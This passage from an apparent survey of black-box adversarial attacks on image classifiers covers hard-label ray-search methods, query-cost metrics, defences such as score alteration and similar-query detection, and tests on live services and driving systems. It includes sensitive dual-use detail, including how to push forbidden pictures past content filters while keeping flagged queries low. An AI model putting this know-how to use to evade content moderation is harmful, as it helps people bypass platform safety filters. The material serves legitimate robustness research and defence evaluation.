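Here r(θ) is the distance to the boundary along the ray in direction θ, and the attacker wants the θ that minimizes it. The label jumps from one class to another, but r(θ) usually changes smoothly with θ, so the attacker can estimate the gradient of r much as a score-based attack would.

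Computing each value requires a binary search along the ray, which takes tens of queries and is reliable only near a known crossing, because a ray can cross the boundary more than once. A finite difference needs two such values. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) report in *Sign-OPT* that OPT therefore needed about 20,000 queries for a single image.

Sign-OPT gets the sign of a change in r from one query. Once the attacker knows r(θ), they tilt the direction slightly and query the image at the old distance:

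x + r(θ) · (θ + h·u) / ‖θ + h·u‖

If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer in the new direction, so r has fallen. If the label is still correct, the boundary is normally further away, so r has risen, but this inference can fail if the new ray has already passed through a wrong-label region and out again.

In the two-pixel example, the boundary in the direction (0.6, 0.8) is at distance r = 0.467. Moving the same distance in the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives the image (0.573, 0.480), which the model mislabels. The boundary in that direction is nearer, at 0.35. Moving the same distance in the direction (0.50, 0.87) gives an image whose first pixel is 0.433, which the model labels correctly. The boundary in that direction is farther, at 0.56.

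Sign-OPT multiplies each random direction u by the sign of the change in r, averages the results, and moves θ in the direction opposite to the average. It then finds the new r(θ) by binary search. A typical round uses 200 probes. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier methods. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT ended with slightly smaller changes to the images.

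They also proved that after T rounds with Q probes each, the expected length of the gradient of r is at most of the order of

√(d/T) + d/√Q

The proof assumes that r is smooth, its gradient is bounded, and the noise in the gradient estimates is symmetric with a single peak. More rounds don't reduce the second term, and Q must grow with d² to keep that term constant for larger images. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why 200 probes are enough for a photograph.

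### What the attacker loses by seeing only signs

The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is a more useful measure. Let g be the gradient scaled to length 1, let u_1, …, u_q be orthonormal probe directions, and let a_i = g · u_i be the slope along each. With exact slopes, the squared cosine averages q/d, as it does for a score-based attack.

An attacker who knows only the signs uses Σ sign(a_i)·u_i. This vector has length √q and its inner product with g is Σ |a_i|, so

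cos² = (Σ |a_i|)² / q = (1/q) · ( Σ a_i² + Σ_{i≠j} |a_i|·|a_j| )

Each of the q squares averages 1/d. Each of the q(q − 1) mixed products averages 2/(πd), because the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian number is √(2/π). Together they give

E[cos²] = ( 2(q − 1)/π + 1 ) / d

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* uses this formula to scale its estimates. With q = 1,000 probes on a 224 × 224 photograph, the cosine is about 0.065 with signs and 0.082 with exact slopes. For large q, using signs instead of exact slopes lowers the cosine by about 20%, which the attacker can offset with 57% more probes.

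A label-only attacker can also measure exact slopes, but only by binary search. At ten queries per slope, 1,000 queries yield 100 slopes and a cosine of 0.026, so measuring signs is a much better use of queries. It even compares well with using confidence scores, where 1,000 queries at two per slope yield 500 slopes and a cosine of 0.058.

A label-only attack is therefore handicapped mainly by having to start with a large change, stay near the boundary and use queries on binary searches, rather than by the quality of its estimate. A score-based attack can start at the original image.

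### RayS and ADBA

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump search a continuous space of directions. Under an L-infinity limit, an attacker can consider only directions v whose entries are all +1 or −1, as the Square Attack does. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches this set without estimating a gradient.

RayS starts with a direction v whose entries are all +1 and finds the smallest r for which x + r·v has a wrong label. It then flips the signs in one block of entries at a time and queries the new direction at the current r. If the label is correct, RayS drops the new direction after this one query; otherwise, it uses binary search to find the smaller r. The first block is the whole image, followed by halves, quarters and so on.

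Suppose a model mislabels a four-pixel image when the change δ satisfies w · δ ≥ 0.2, with w = (0.5, 0.3, −0.4, −0.2). If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the first direction (1, 1, 1, 1) needs r = 1. Flipping all four signs or only the first half fails the check. Flipping the second half gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which passes, and the binary search lowers r to about 0.14. Every sign now matches that of the corresponding weight in w, so no other direction does better.

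For a real network, Chen and Gu prove only that, given enough queries, the simple version of RayS, which flips one entry at a time, ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. They also tested published defences with RayS, and the accuracy of some models was as much as 28 percentage points lower than under PGD.

The binary searches still use most of the queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these searches by comparing two flipped directions with each other. If only one gives a wrong label at the current r, the attack keeps that direction. If both do, the attack tries other values of r until only one does. A trial value at the median of the possible boundary distances separates two independent directions with probability 2 · ½ · ½ = ½, so the attack needs two trials on average, with two queries each. In tests, ADBA used 4.3 to 4.8 queries per comparison,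 and a version that estimates the median, ADBA-md, used 3.4 to 3.9. A binary search in RayS took about 10.

Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with ρ = 0.05 under L-infinity and at most 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
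| OPT | 25.1% (1,473) | 9.2% (2,097) | 16.2% (3,292) |
| Sign-OPT | 42.5% (2,575) | 22.5% (3,042) | 30.8% (3,499) |
| HopSkipJump | 29.5% (589) | 12.7% (1,220) | 18.8% (997) |
| RayS | 100% (470) | 98.8% (1,244) | 98.8% (1,005) |
| ADBA-md | 100% (198) | 99.3% (686) | 99.8% (652) |

HopSkipJump's results in later tests are hard to reconcile with its designers' own. The designers reported a median L-infinity change of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, which would mean a success rate well above 50% at ρ = 0.05. Liu and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50, measured a success rate of 15% after 100 queries and only 21% after 5,000. Such a small increase suggests that the runs stalled rather than ran out of queries. RayS probably has an advantage under L-infinity, but these tests may overstate it.

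### Smaller search spaces and boundary geometry

Label-only attacks can also restrict their probes to a smaller space, as the low-frequency version of the Boundary Attack does. QEBA does this for HopSkipJump. It draws probes from low frequencies, from small images enlarged to full size, or from directions in which the data typically varies.

A 299 × 299 image has 268,203 values, and a 56 × 56 grid in three colours has 9,408, which is 28.5 times fewer. If the smaller space contains a share p of the gradient's squared length, then by the formula for signs, restricting the search to that space multiplies the expected squared cosine by about 28.5·p. The restriction therefore helps if p is above 3.5%.

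Other attacks use geometry instead of gradient estimates. GeoDA treats the boundary as locally flat, SurFree tries directions chosen by geometric rules, and the Triangle Attack uses the law of sines to find smaller changes within a low-frequency space. CGBA searches along a semicircle in a plane. This suits a flat boundary because the lines from the boundary point nearest the original image to the original and current images meet at a right angle, so that point lies on the circle whose diameter joins the two images.

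In tests on the network Inception-v4, searching a smaller space seems to have mattered more than the geometry. After 2,000 untargeted queries, the mean L2 distance was 44.5 for HopSkipJump and 38.5 for SurFree, which searches the full space. It was 16.5 for QEBA and 15.1 for CGBA-H, a variant of CGBA that searches a smaller space.

### Momentum and surrogate gradients

These figures come from *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, whose own method, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It keeps the current direction θ and a second vector m, which accumulates earlier updates. Each round:

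1. Mixes the two into a look-ahead direction, (1 − α)·θ + α·m.
2. Estimates the gradient of r there from the signs of q orthonormal probes, and measures the slope along the combined estimate with a finite difference.
3. Updates θ with this estimate, and m with the same estimate divided by the expected squared cosine.

The q probes capture only a small part of the gradient, so the division in step 3 scales up the estimate to make it correct on average, which the convergence proof requires. For 1,000 probes on a 224 × 224 photograph, the division multiplies the estimate by 236.

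The proof shows that the error of an idealised version of the attack falls as 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. But it assumes that r is smooth and convex, which is only possible if r is the same in every direction, so the case for momentum has to rest on the experiments. Since r depends only on direction, r(θ₁ + k·θ₂) approaches r(θ₂) as k grows. A convex function that levels off in this way can't start below its limit, so r(θ₁) ≥ r(θ₂). Swapping the two directions gives r(θ₂) ≥ r(θ₁), so the two values must be equal.

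PARS-OPT adds gradients from surrogate models. The attacker can't differentiate the binary search that computes a surrogate's r, so the attack finds the surrogate's boundary along θ, holds that distance fixed, and differentiates the surrogate's score margin with respect to θ. This gradient lies along the same line as the gradient of the surrogate's r. PARS-OPT then measures the slope of the target's r along each surrogate gradient with a finite difference and uses signs for the remaining random probes.

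The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows mean L2 distances on Inception-v4. Prior-OPT is a 2025 ray search method that also uses surrogates. ARS-OPT-S draws its probes from the 56 × 56 space.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
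| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

Momentum alone didn't help the untargeted attack on this network, where ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT. It did help the targeted attack, as well as untargeted attacks on a Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture (7.21 against 9.90 after 10,000 queries). The gap was larger on CLIP, a model that matches images with text (24.02 against 35.71).

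Surrogates helped most early in untargeted attacks. By 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT was only slightly ahead of Prior-OPT and the surrogate-free QEBA. In targeted attacks, searching a smaller space without a surrogate gave the best result.

### A starting direction that costs no queries

RayS and ADBA start with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image and is usually a poor direction. DPAttack, published by Liu and colleagues in January 2026, instead derives its first direction from the image without any queries. It divides the image into small square blocks and writes each block as a sum of DCT waves. It then measures how much the strength of each wave varies from block to block, draws random noise with the same variances, and converts that noise back to pixels. The signs of the resulting pixel values form the first direction.

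On ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction. With a budget of 0.05, many images need little further searching.

DPAttack then flips signs and compares pairs of directions, much like ADBA. It flips whole runs of neighbouring entries that share a sign, whereas ADBA cuts the image into equal blocks regardless of the sign pattern. With 8 × 8 blocks, DPAttack has about 11,000 runs to flip instead of about 150,000 entries.

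The table gives success rates at different query limits for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet images per test and ρ = 0.05. The DPAttack results are for the version that chooses its block size during the attack. TtBA, a 2025 method, combines the current direction with an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
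|---|---|---|---|---|
| TtBA | 0% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is large below 100 queries but disappears by 5,000. On a CLIP model, it succeeded 39.5% of the time with 50 queries, compared with 7.5% for ADBA. It also fooled Google's image-labelling service in every test, using 19 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded 53% of the time. Like the Square Attack's, these query counts aren't comparable with SimBA's.

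The gain was much smaller on adversarially trained models. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images and ADBA on 45.0%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 21.0% and 20.0%.

An experiment with 500 queries on a vision transformer tested the two ideas separately. The full method succeeded 85.5% of the time. Starting from Gaussian noise lowered the success rate to 70.5%, and flipping equal blocks instead of runs lowered it to 77.0%.

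The theory behind both ideas has weak points. The choice of noise assumes that models are most sensitive to the waves that vary most in natural images. For brightness, which affects the models more than colour does, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. The proof that flipping runs is better assumes that the gradient has the same sign throughout small blocks. Among the largest 2% of gradient entries, Liu and colleagues found that these blocks were only about one pixel long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers.

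DPAttack is also untargeted. Liu and colleagues point out that its noise doesn't guide the image towards any particular class.

### GuidedRay for targeted attacks

A targeted ray search must first find a direction that reaches the target class. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) tested RayS on this task, and RayS did not succeed on any of the 1,000 ImageNet images within 5,000 queries.

GuidedRay uses at least one image that the model already assigns to the target class. It randomly alters this reference image by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing colours. The signs of the differences between the altered image and the original give a candidate direction. One query tests this direction at the same L2 distance as the altered image. If the model returns the target class, GuidedRay continues with the RayS search. Otherwise, it tries another candidate.

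Both the choice of reference picture and the variety of directions tested matter. On ImageNet, 10.1% of directions based on a picture of the target class reached that class somewhere along the ray, compared with 0.5% of directions based on other pictures. On CIFAR-100, giving RayS a single direction from a reference picture helped only modestly, while testing many altered versions helped much more.

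The main comparison used 1,000 images per dataset and one reference picture per attack, without surrogates. The limit was 0.03 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.2 on ImageNet. Bounce is a label-only attack from 2024.

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% |
| | Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% |
| | GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | HopSkipJump | 1.4% | 16.6% |
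| | Bounce | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| | GuidedRay | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| | Bounce | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| | GuidedRay | 24.6% | 40.2% |

Most attacks failed even though the ImageNet limit of 0.2 allows every value to change by up to 51 brightness levels, four times the budget in the untargeted tests above.

Finding a starting direction appears to be the main obstacle. With one reference picture, GuidedRay found one for only 42.0% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries, close to its final success rate of 40.2% within 5,000. With ten reference pictures, it found a starting direction for 75.1% of images within 10,000 queries. With 30, the attack succeeded 77.4% of the time within 5,000 queries, although the rival attacks weren't given extra pictures. The reported acceptance rate of 47.2% for the one-query test on ImageNet doesn't fit these results, because at that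 rate nearly every run would find a starting direction within a few queries.

Against two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples, GuidedRay succeeded 5.7% of the time after 5,000 queries, while no other attack tested exceeded 1.3%. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it did about as well as RayS, with success rates of 93.9% and 93.4%.

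## What query counts measure, and defences that raise the cost of querying

An average query count is hard to interpret without the success rate, the perturbation budget, the attacker's access and goal, and the target model. Mahmood and Rathbun collected published results for 20 black-box attacks, and their ImageNet figures show how much just one of these conditions can matter. Every attack in the table succeeded at least 98.9% of the time.

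| What changes | Attack and network | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Limit: L-infinity 0.05 to L2 5 | Square Attack, ResNet-50 | 73 to 616 |
| Network: ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | Square Attack, L-infinity 0.05 | 73 to 197 |
| Goal: untargeted to targeted | TREMBA (uses scores), ResNet-34 | 27 to 443 |
| Access: scores to labels | Square Attack to RayS, Inception-v3, L-infinity | 197 to 748 |

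Papers also differ in what they count as a success. Mahmood and Rathbun list three possible conditions: the label is wrong, the number of queries is within a limit, and the size of the change is within a limit. By their classification, only two of the 14 score-based and decision-based attacks, QEBA and SurFree, required all three. On Inception-v3, the reported success rate was 98% for ZO-ADMM, a score-based attack, and 92.2% for the Square Attack. But the Square Attack had to stay within an L2 distance of 5, while a wrong label at any distance counted as a success for ZO-ADMM, so the higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger.

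### Means, medians and failures

Even with all these conditions fixed, the choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. Suppose two attacks need the following invented numbers of queries on the same five images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100 | 200 | 300 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 2,920 | 300 |
| Attack B | 800 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

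A has the lower median query count, but B has the lower mean. A succeeds on three of the five images whether the limit is 500 or 2,000 queries, while B succeeds on none at 500 and all five at 2,000.

Many papers average only over successful attacks. At the limit of 2,000, that gives 200 queries for A and 1,000 for B, so A looks five times as efficient although it fails on two images. A fairer figure includes the queries that the failures used up. If an attack succeeds on a share α of images, with an average of q queries per success and a limit of B queries, the total per success is

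q + B·(1 − α)/α

This gives 1,533 for A and 1,000 for B. The right statistic depends on the attacker's aim. A is the better choice for someone who has many forbidden pictures and needs any one of them to pass a filter, because that attacker cares about the easiest images. Someone who must alter one particular picture has more reason to choose B.

Plotting attack success against the number of queries avoids having to choose a single summary figure. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted the accuracy of eight models against both the number of queries and the perturbation budget.

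### Independent comparisons

Mahmood and Rathbun took their numbers from the original papers, so their comparison doesn't control for differences in networks, images and settings. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks in one framework, on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Among the query-based attacks, MCG did best with scores and CISA did best with labels alone. Score-based attacks that use a surrogate model, including MCG and the method of Cheng and colleagues, were the most efficient in both queries and perturbation size.

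Zheng and colleagues also found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack, whichever method is used. Two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, resisted the attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. An attack's average query count therefore depends partly on which images and networks its designers chose. The benchmark covers methods published up to 2023, so it leaves out ADBA, DPAttack and GuidedRay.

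*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which fixes the number of forward and backward passes through the network and measures how close each attack comes to the smallest change that any tested attack found. This shows whether an attack stopped too early, which a success rate at one budget may not show. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, but the same measure would work for black-box ones.

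### Money and time

The table converts query counts into money and time. The costs use Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand images and scale in proportion to it. The times assume that the service answers each query in 0.2 seconds and that the attacker waits for each reply before sending the next query.

| Attack | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack on Google's service | 19 | $0.03 | 4 seconds |
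| Square Attack on ResNet-50 | 73 | $0.11 | 15 seconds |
| SimBA on ResNet-50 | 1,665 | $2.50 | 6 minutes |
| An attack with 100,000 queries | 100,000 | $150 | 5.6 hours |
| Boundary Attack until it converges | 1,200,000 | $1,800 | 2.8 days |

Two attacks with the same query count can take different amounts of time. HopSkipJump sends a hundred or more queries that don't depend on one another, so an attacker can submit them all at once. But with SimBA and the Square Attack, the attacker needs each reply before choosing the next image.

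At these prices, the fee does little to deter the newer attacks. Whether the provider notices the queries and reacts matters more.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a plain count misses the main cost of attacking a security filter. A social media platform expects harmless pictures, and accepting one more costs the attacker almost nothing. A picture that the filter flags as forbidden may get the account slowed down or closed. They propose the cost

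Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c_0 is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Suppose a platform closes an account after ten flagged pictures and a new account costs $2, so that each flagged query costs $0.20. An attack with 1,752 queries, of which 953 are flagged, then costs about $191 in accounts, compared with $2.63 in fees at Google's old price.

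Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so they treated each picture's original label as the one that raises an alarm. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or L-infinity distance of 0.031.

| Limit | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
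| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

The Boundary Attack needs 53% fewer queries than OPT, but the filter flags only 23% fewer. Score-based attacks such as SimBA do worse by this measure because they start from the original picture and stop when its label changes, so the filter would flag every query except the last.

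HopSkipJump had poor L-infinity results in the later tests from the previous section, but in this table it reached a median change well within those tests' budget in under 5,000 queries. This suggests that those tests used poor settings.

Debenedetti and colleagues then built attacks that replace some flagged queries with a larger number of harmless ones. Their version of RayS reduced alarms by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. It also evaded a commercial detector of explicit images, with 2.2 times fewer alarms than ordinary RayS. The trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump, which needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to reduce alarms by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. With the L2 figures above, even the best ends of these ranges would mean about 279,000 extra queries to avoid 424 alarms. That is worthwhile only if an alarm is at least 660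 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query.

Nobody outside the platform knows the true ratio, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that papers report both counts. *Rewriting the Budget* adapts label-only attacks to any given ratio by changing both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to lower the total cost.

### Withholding scores

The simplest defence against score-based attacks is to return only the label. But ordinary users then can't tell a confident answer from a doubtful one, and attackers can switch to a label-only method. In the first table of this section, that switch raised the average from 197 queries to 748 per image, or from $0.30 to $1.12 at the old Google price. The defence was far more effective in 2018, when the label-only version of NES typically needed more than two million queries for a targeted attack.

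Withholding scores still seems to hinder targeted attacks. TREMBA, which uses scores, succeeded on 99.4% of images with an average of 443 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05. GuidedRay, which uses only labels and one reference picture, succeeded on 40.2% within 5,000 queries, even though its perturbation budget was four times as large. The comparison is only rough, because the attacks were tested on different networks and TREMBA also uses another model.

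### Random and altered scores

A provider can instead return scores that are less useful to an attacker. Some defences add random noise to the input or to the model's raw outputs. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the raw outputs by one random positive number. This never changes the label, but it can greatly change the scores. If the raw outputs for two classes are 2 and 1, multiplying them by 0.5 gives the top class a score of 0.62, and multiplying them by 10 gives it 0.99995. An attacker who compares the scores of two images can't easily tell whether the images or the random numbers caused the difference.

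An attacker can weaken this protection by sending each image k times and averaging the outputs. If the noise is independent across queries, averaging shrinks it by a factor of √k. Ten repeats therefore cut the noise to about a third but require ten times as many queries.

The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* is deterministic, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. Let M be the top score minus the second-highest score. The attacker wants to lower M and estimates its gradient from the replies. The defence returns altered scores, whose margin is M̃, and chooses them to

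minimise ∇M(x) · ∇M̃(x), with a total change to the scores of at most 0.5

The product is smallest when the gradient that the attacker measures points directly away from the true one. To find suitable scores, the defence calculates how each raw output responds to each input value and then runs an approximate optimisation. On ImageNet, it optimises only 20 scores to save time. If the top label has changed, the defence restores the original.

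The team tested each defence with a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing at most 1,000 queries per image. AAA, an earlier deterministic defence, alters the scores so that the margin appears to rise over short stretches where it really falls. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Defence | Bandit, L2 | Bandit, L-infinity | Square, L2 | Square, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 99.4% |
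| Noise on the input | 11.6% | 41.5% | 24.9% | 80.5% |
| Noise on the raw outputs | 12.5% | 47.7% | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Random logit scaling | 4.2% | 25.1% | 12.8% | 47.3% |
| AAA | 3.3% | 38.1% | 9.8% | 43.4% |
| Gradient confusion | 0.9% | 28.1% | 4.2% | 30.7% |

The average number of queries per successful attack can make a defence appear to help the attacker. For the Square Attack under L-infinity, gradient confusion lowered this average from 112 to 11, because the attack still succeeded only on the easiest images. If failed attacks are included and each is assumed to have used all 1,000 queries, the total per success rose 19-fold, from about 119 to 2,267. At the old Google price, 2,267 queries would still cost only $3.40.

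On a vision transformer, other defences sometimes did better than gradient confusion. For example, the Square Attack under L-infinity succeeded 33.8% of the time against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA.

### How far the confusion goes

The measured gradient rarely points opposite to the true one. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the two ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many values near 50°. At 50°, a small step along the measured gradient still makes 64% as much progress as one along the true gradient. If nothing else changed, an attacker who estimates gradients could make up for this with about 2.4 times as many queries. The fall in success rates looks too large for the angle alone to explain, and the designers say their angle measurements don't establish the cause. Because the tests capped attacks at 1,000 queries, they also don't show how the defence would hold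 up against an attacker who makes more.

The designers tried two adaptive versions of the Square Attack on the vision transformer. One averaged ten replies per image and succeeded 24.0% of the time, and the other reversed direction when progress stalled and succeeded 30.1% of the time. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time. These lower rates are weak evidence of robustness, since averaging identical replies only wastes queries.

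An attacker's more obvious response is to ignore the scores. The defence preserves every label, so label-only attacks work equally well with or without it. On an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, the label-only DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries. With the same budget and query limit, the bandit attack succeeded on 35.7% against a ResNet-50 with gradient confusion. The defence therefore can't protect a model better than withholding the scores would, but it still gives users approximate scores.

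Those scores can be quite inaccurate. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to each image's scores added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for random logit scaling. A change of that size could turn scores of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) into (0.61, 0.35, 0.04). This wouldn't affect a user who only wants the label, but a user who sends every answer below 0.80 to a human reviewer would now send this one. The defence also makes each reply about 15% slower.

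### Randomness and label-only attacks

Randomness can also disturb attacks that use only labels. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that a defence with random predictions resisted both score-based and decision-based attacks well. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) showed that such resistance can come from a weakness in the attack.

HopSkipJump relies on binary search, where one wrong label sends the rest of the search to the wrong side of the boundary. On an MNIST digit, a search takes about 15 queries. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, all 15 are right only 46% of the time. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label raises this to 90% but triples the number of queries.

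PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It keeps a probability for each possible position of the boundary and each possible noise level, queries the point that should reveal the most, and updates the probabilities after each reply. It then works out how many probes it needs for a gradient estimate as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be without noise. With n probes that are each wrong with probability ν, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

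1 / √( 1 + (d − 1)/(n·a²) ), with a = (1 − 2ν)·√(2/π)

To keep the cosine constant when a fraction ν of the labels is wrong, the number of probes n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ν)². That means 23% more probes when 5% of the labels are wrong, 56% more at 10%, and four times as many at 25%. At 50%, the replies contain no information, so no number of probes is enough.

The table gives median distances on MNIST, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided by the square root of the number of input values.

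| Wrong labels | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

They also tested published defences that add noise to the input, randomly crop and resize it, or switch off random parts of the network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found changes about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same models without randomness. The defences therefore added almost no distance to the boundary, but they increased the number of queries needed. At high noise levels, a single attack could need a million queries, costing $1,500 at the old Google price.

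They also point to a flaw in adversarial accuracy as a measure for random models. Noise lowers accuracy even on unchanged images, so lower accuracy doesn't always mean a stronger attack. They instead measure the distance to the point where the correct and the wrong label are equally likely.

### Detecting many similar queries

Query-based attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this to detect attacks. The system computes a fingerprint for each incoming image. The fingerprint is a small set of hashes, short codes that represent randomly chosen samples of the image's content and can't be turned back into the original data. Small changes to an image leave most of its hashes the same. For example, if a fingerprint has 50 hashes, two versions of one picture might share 40, while two unrelated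 pictures might share none. The system flags a query that shares more than a set number of hashes with any earlier query.

Blacklight compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, so an attacker can't avoid detection by opening new accounts. The average comparison time doesn't grow with the number of stored images. The provider clears the store every day or two to save space.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks, including NES, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. Blacklight detected most of them within two to six queries. It needed just under 40 on average to detect the Boundary Attack, because that attack starts from a different picture. Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, compared with less than 2% for an earlier detector. The share of queries flagged matters because an attacker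 with many accounts can continue after each ban. When the provider rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded, while 78% to 100% succeeded against the earlier detector.

The Blacklight paper also simulates attackers who get a perfect gradient from each query and so need very few queries. Blacklight detected all the simulated attacks that used the Carlini-Wagner method and 81% of those that used PGD. Researchers have since shown that adaptive attackers can defeat detectors of this kind.

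The approach suits a service that rarely receives similar images. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a detector like this would probably flag much of the ordinary traffic from a video camera.

### Tests on realistic systems

Tests on live services provide the most direct evidence of attacks outside the laboratory. DPAttack succeeded every time on Google's image-labelling service in January 2026, but success meant only changing the returned labels. Getting a forbidden picture past a platform that also uses account checks, user reports and human reviewers is harder. The same study's results on CLIP, the image-and-text model, came from a copy the researchers controlled, so they provide little evidence about a complete multimodal product.

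Most tests of attacks on driving systems have used recorded data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the model that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They altered the part of each video frame that showed this car. When the car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. That attack was a version of PGD with full access to the model, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do with outputs alone.

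A defence that randomly resizes and pads the frames cut this error to 5 metres. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, it turned an average error of 8 metres into one of 21 metres in the opposite direction.

Chen and colleagues attacked a stop-sign detector with SimBA, the only query-based attack in their study. They retrained the detector in several ways and measured the share of signs each version found. Three of the four versions tested on other attacks' training data still found 98% to 99% of the signs under SimBA, about as many as without an attack. Random noise lowered the share to between 54% and 66%. Since random noise isn't tailored to the model, SimBA's weak result may be due more to small image changes or too few queries than to a robust detector.

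In all these driving tests, the researchers fed altered images straight into the models. No car braked or accelerated in response, so the tests can't show whether the errors would last long enough to cause a crash. An attacker on the road would also have to get the changes in front of the camera, for example by attaching a pattern to the car ahead, and read the model's outputs while searching for changes that work.

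## The Wasserstein distance and how it differs from L-p norms

The attacks so far all limit the change to an image with an L-p norm, which depends only on the per-pixel differences, not on where the pixels are. If a 28 × 28 greyscale image has alternating black and white columns, shifting the pattern one column to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The picture still shows the same stripes, but the L-infinity change is 1 and the L2 change is 28, the largest values possible for an image of this size.

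The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that L-p limits exclude some changes that people can't see, such as moving the whole image up by one pixel, and allow some that people can see, such as noise on a smooth surface. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that removing an important edge can change what people see while barely changing the norm.

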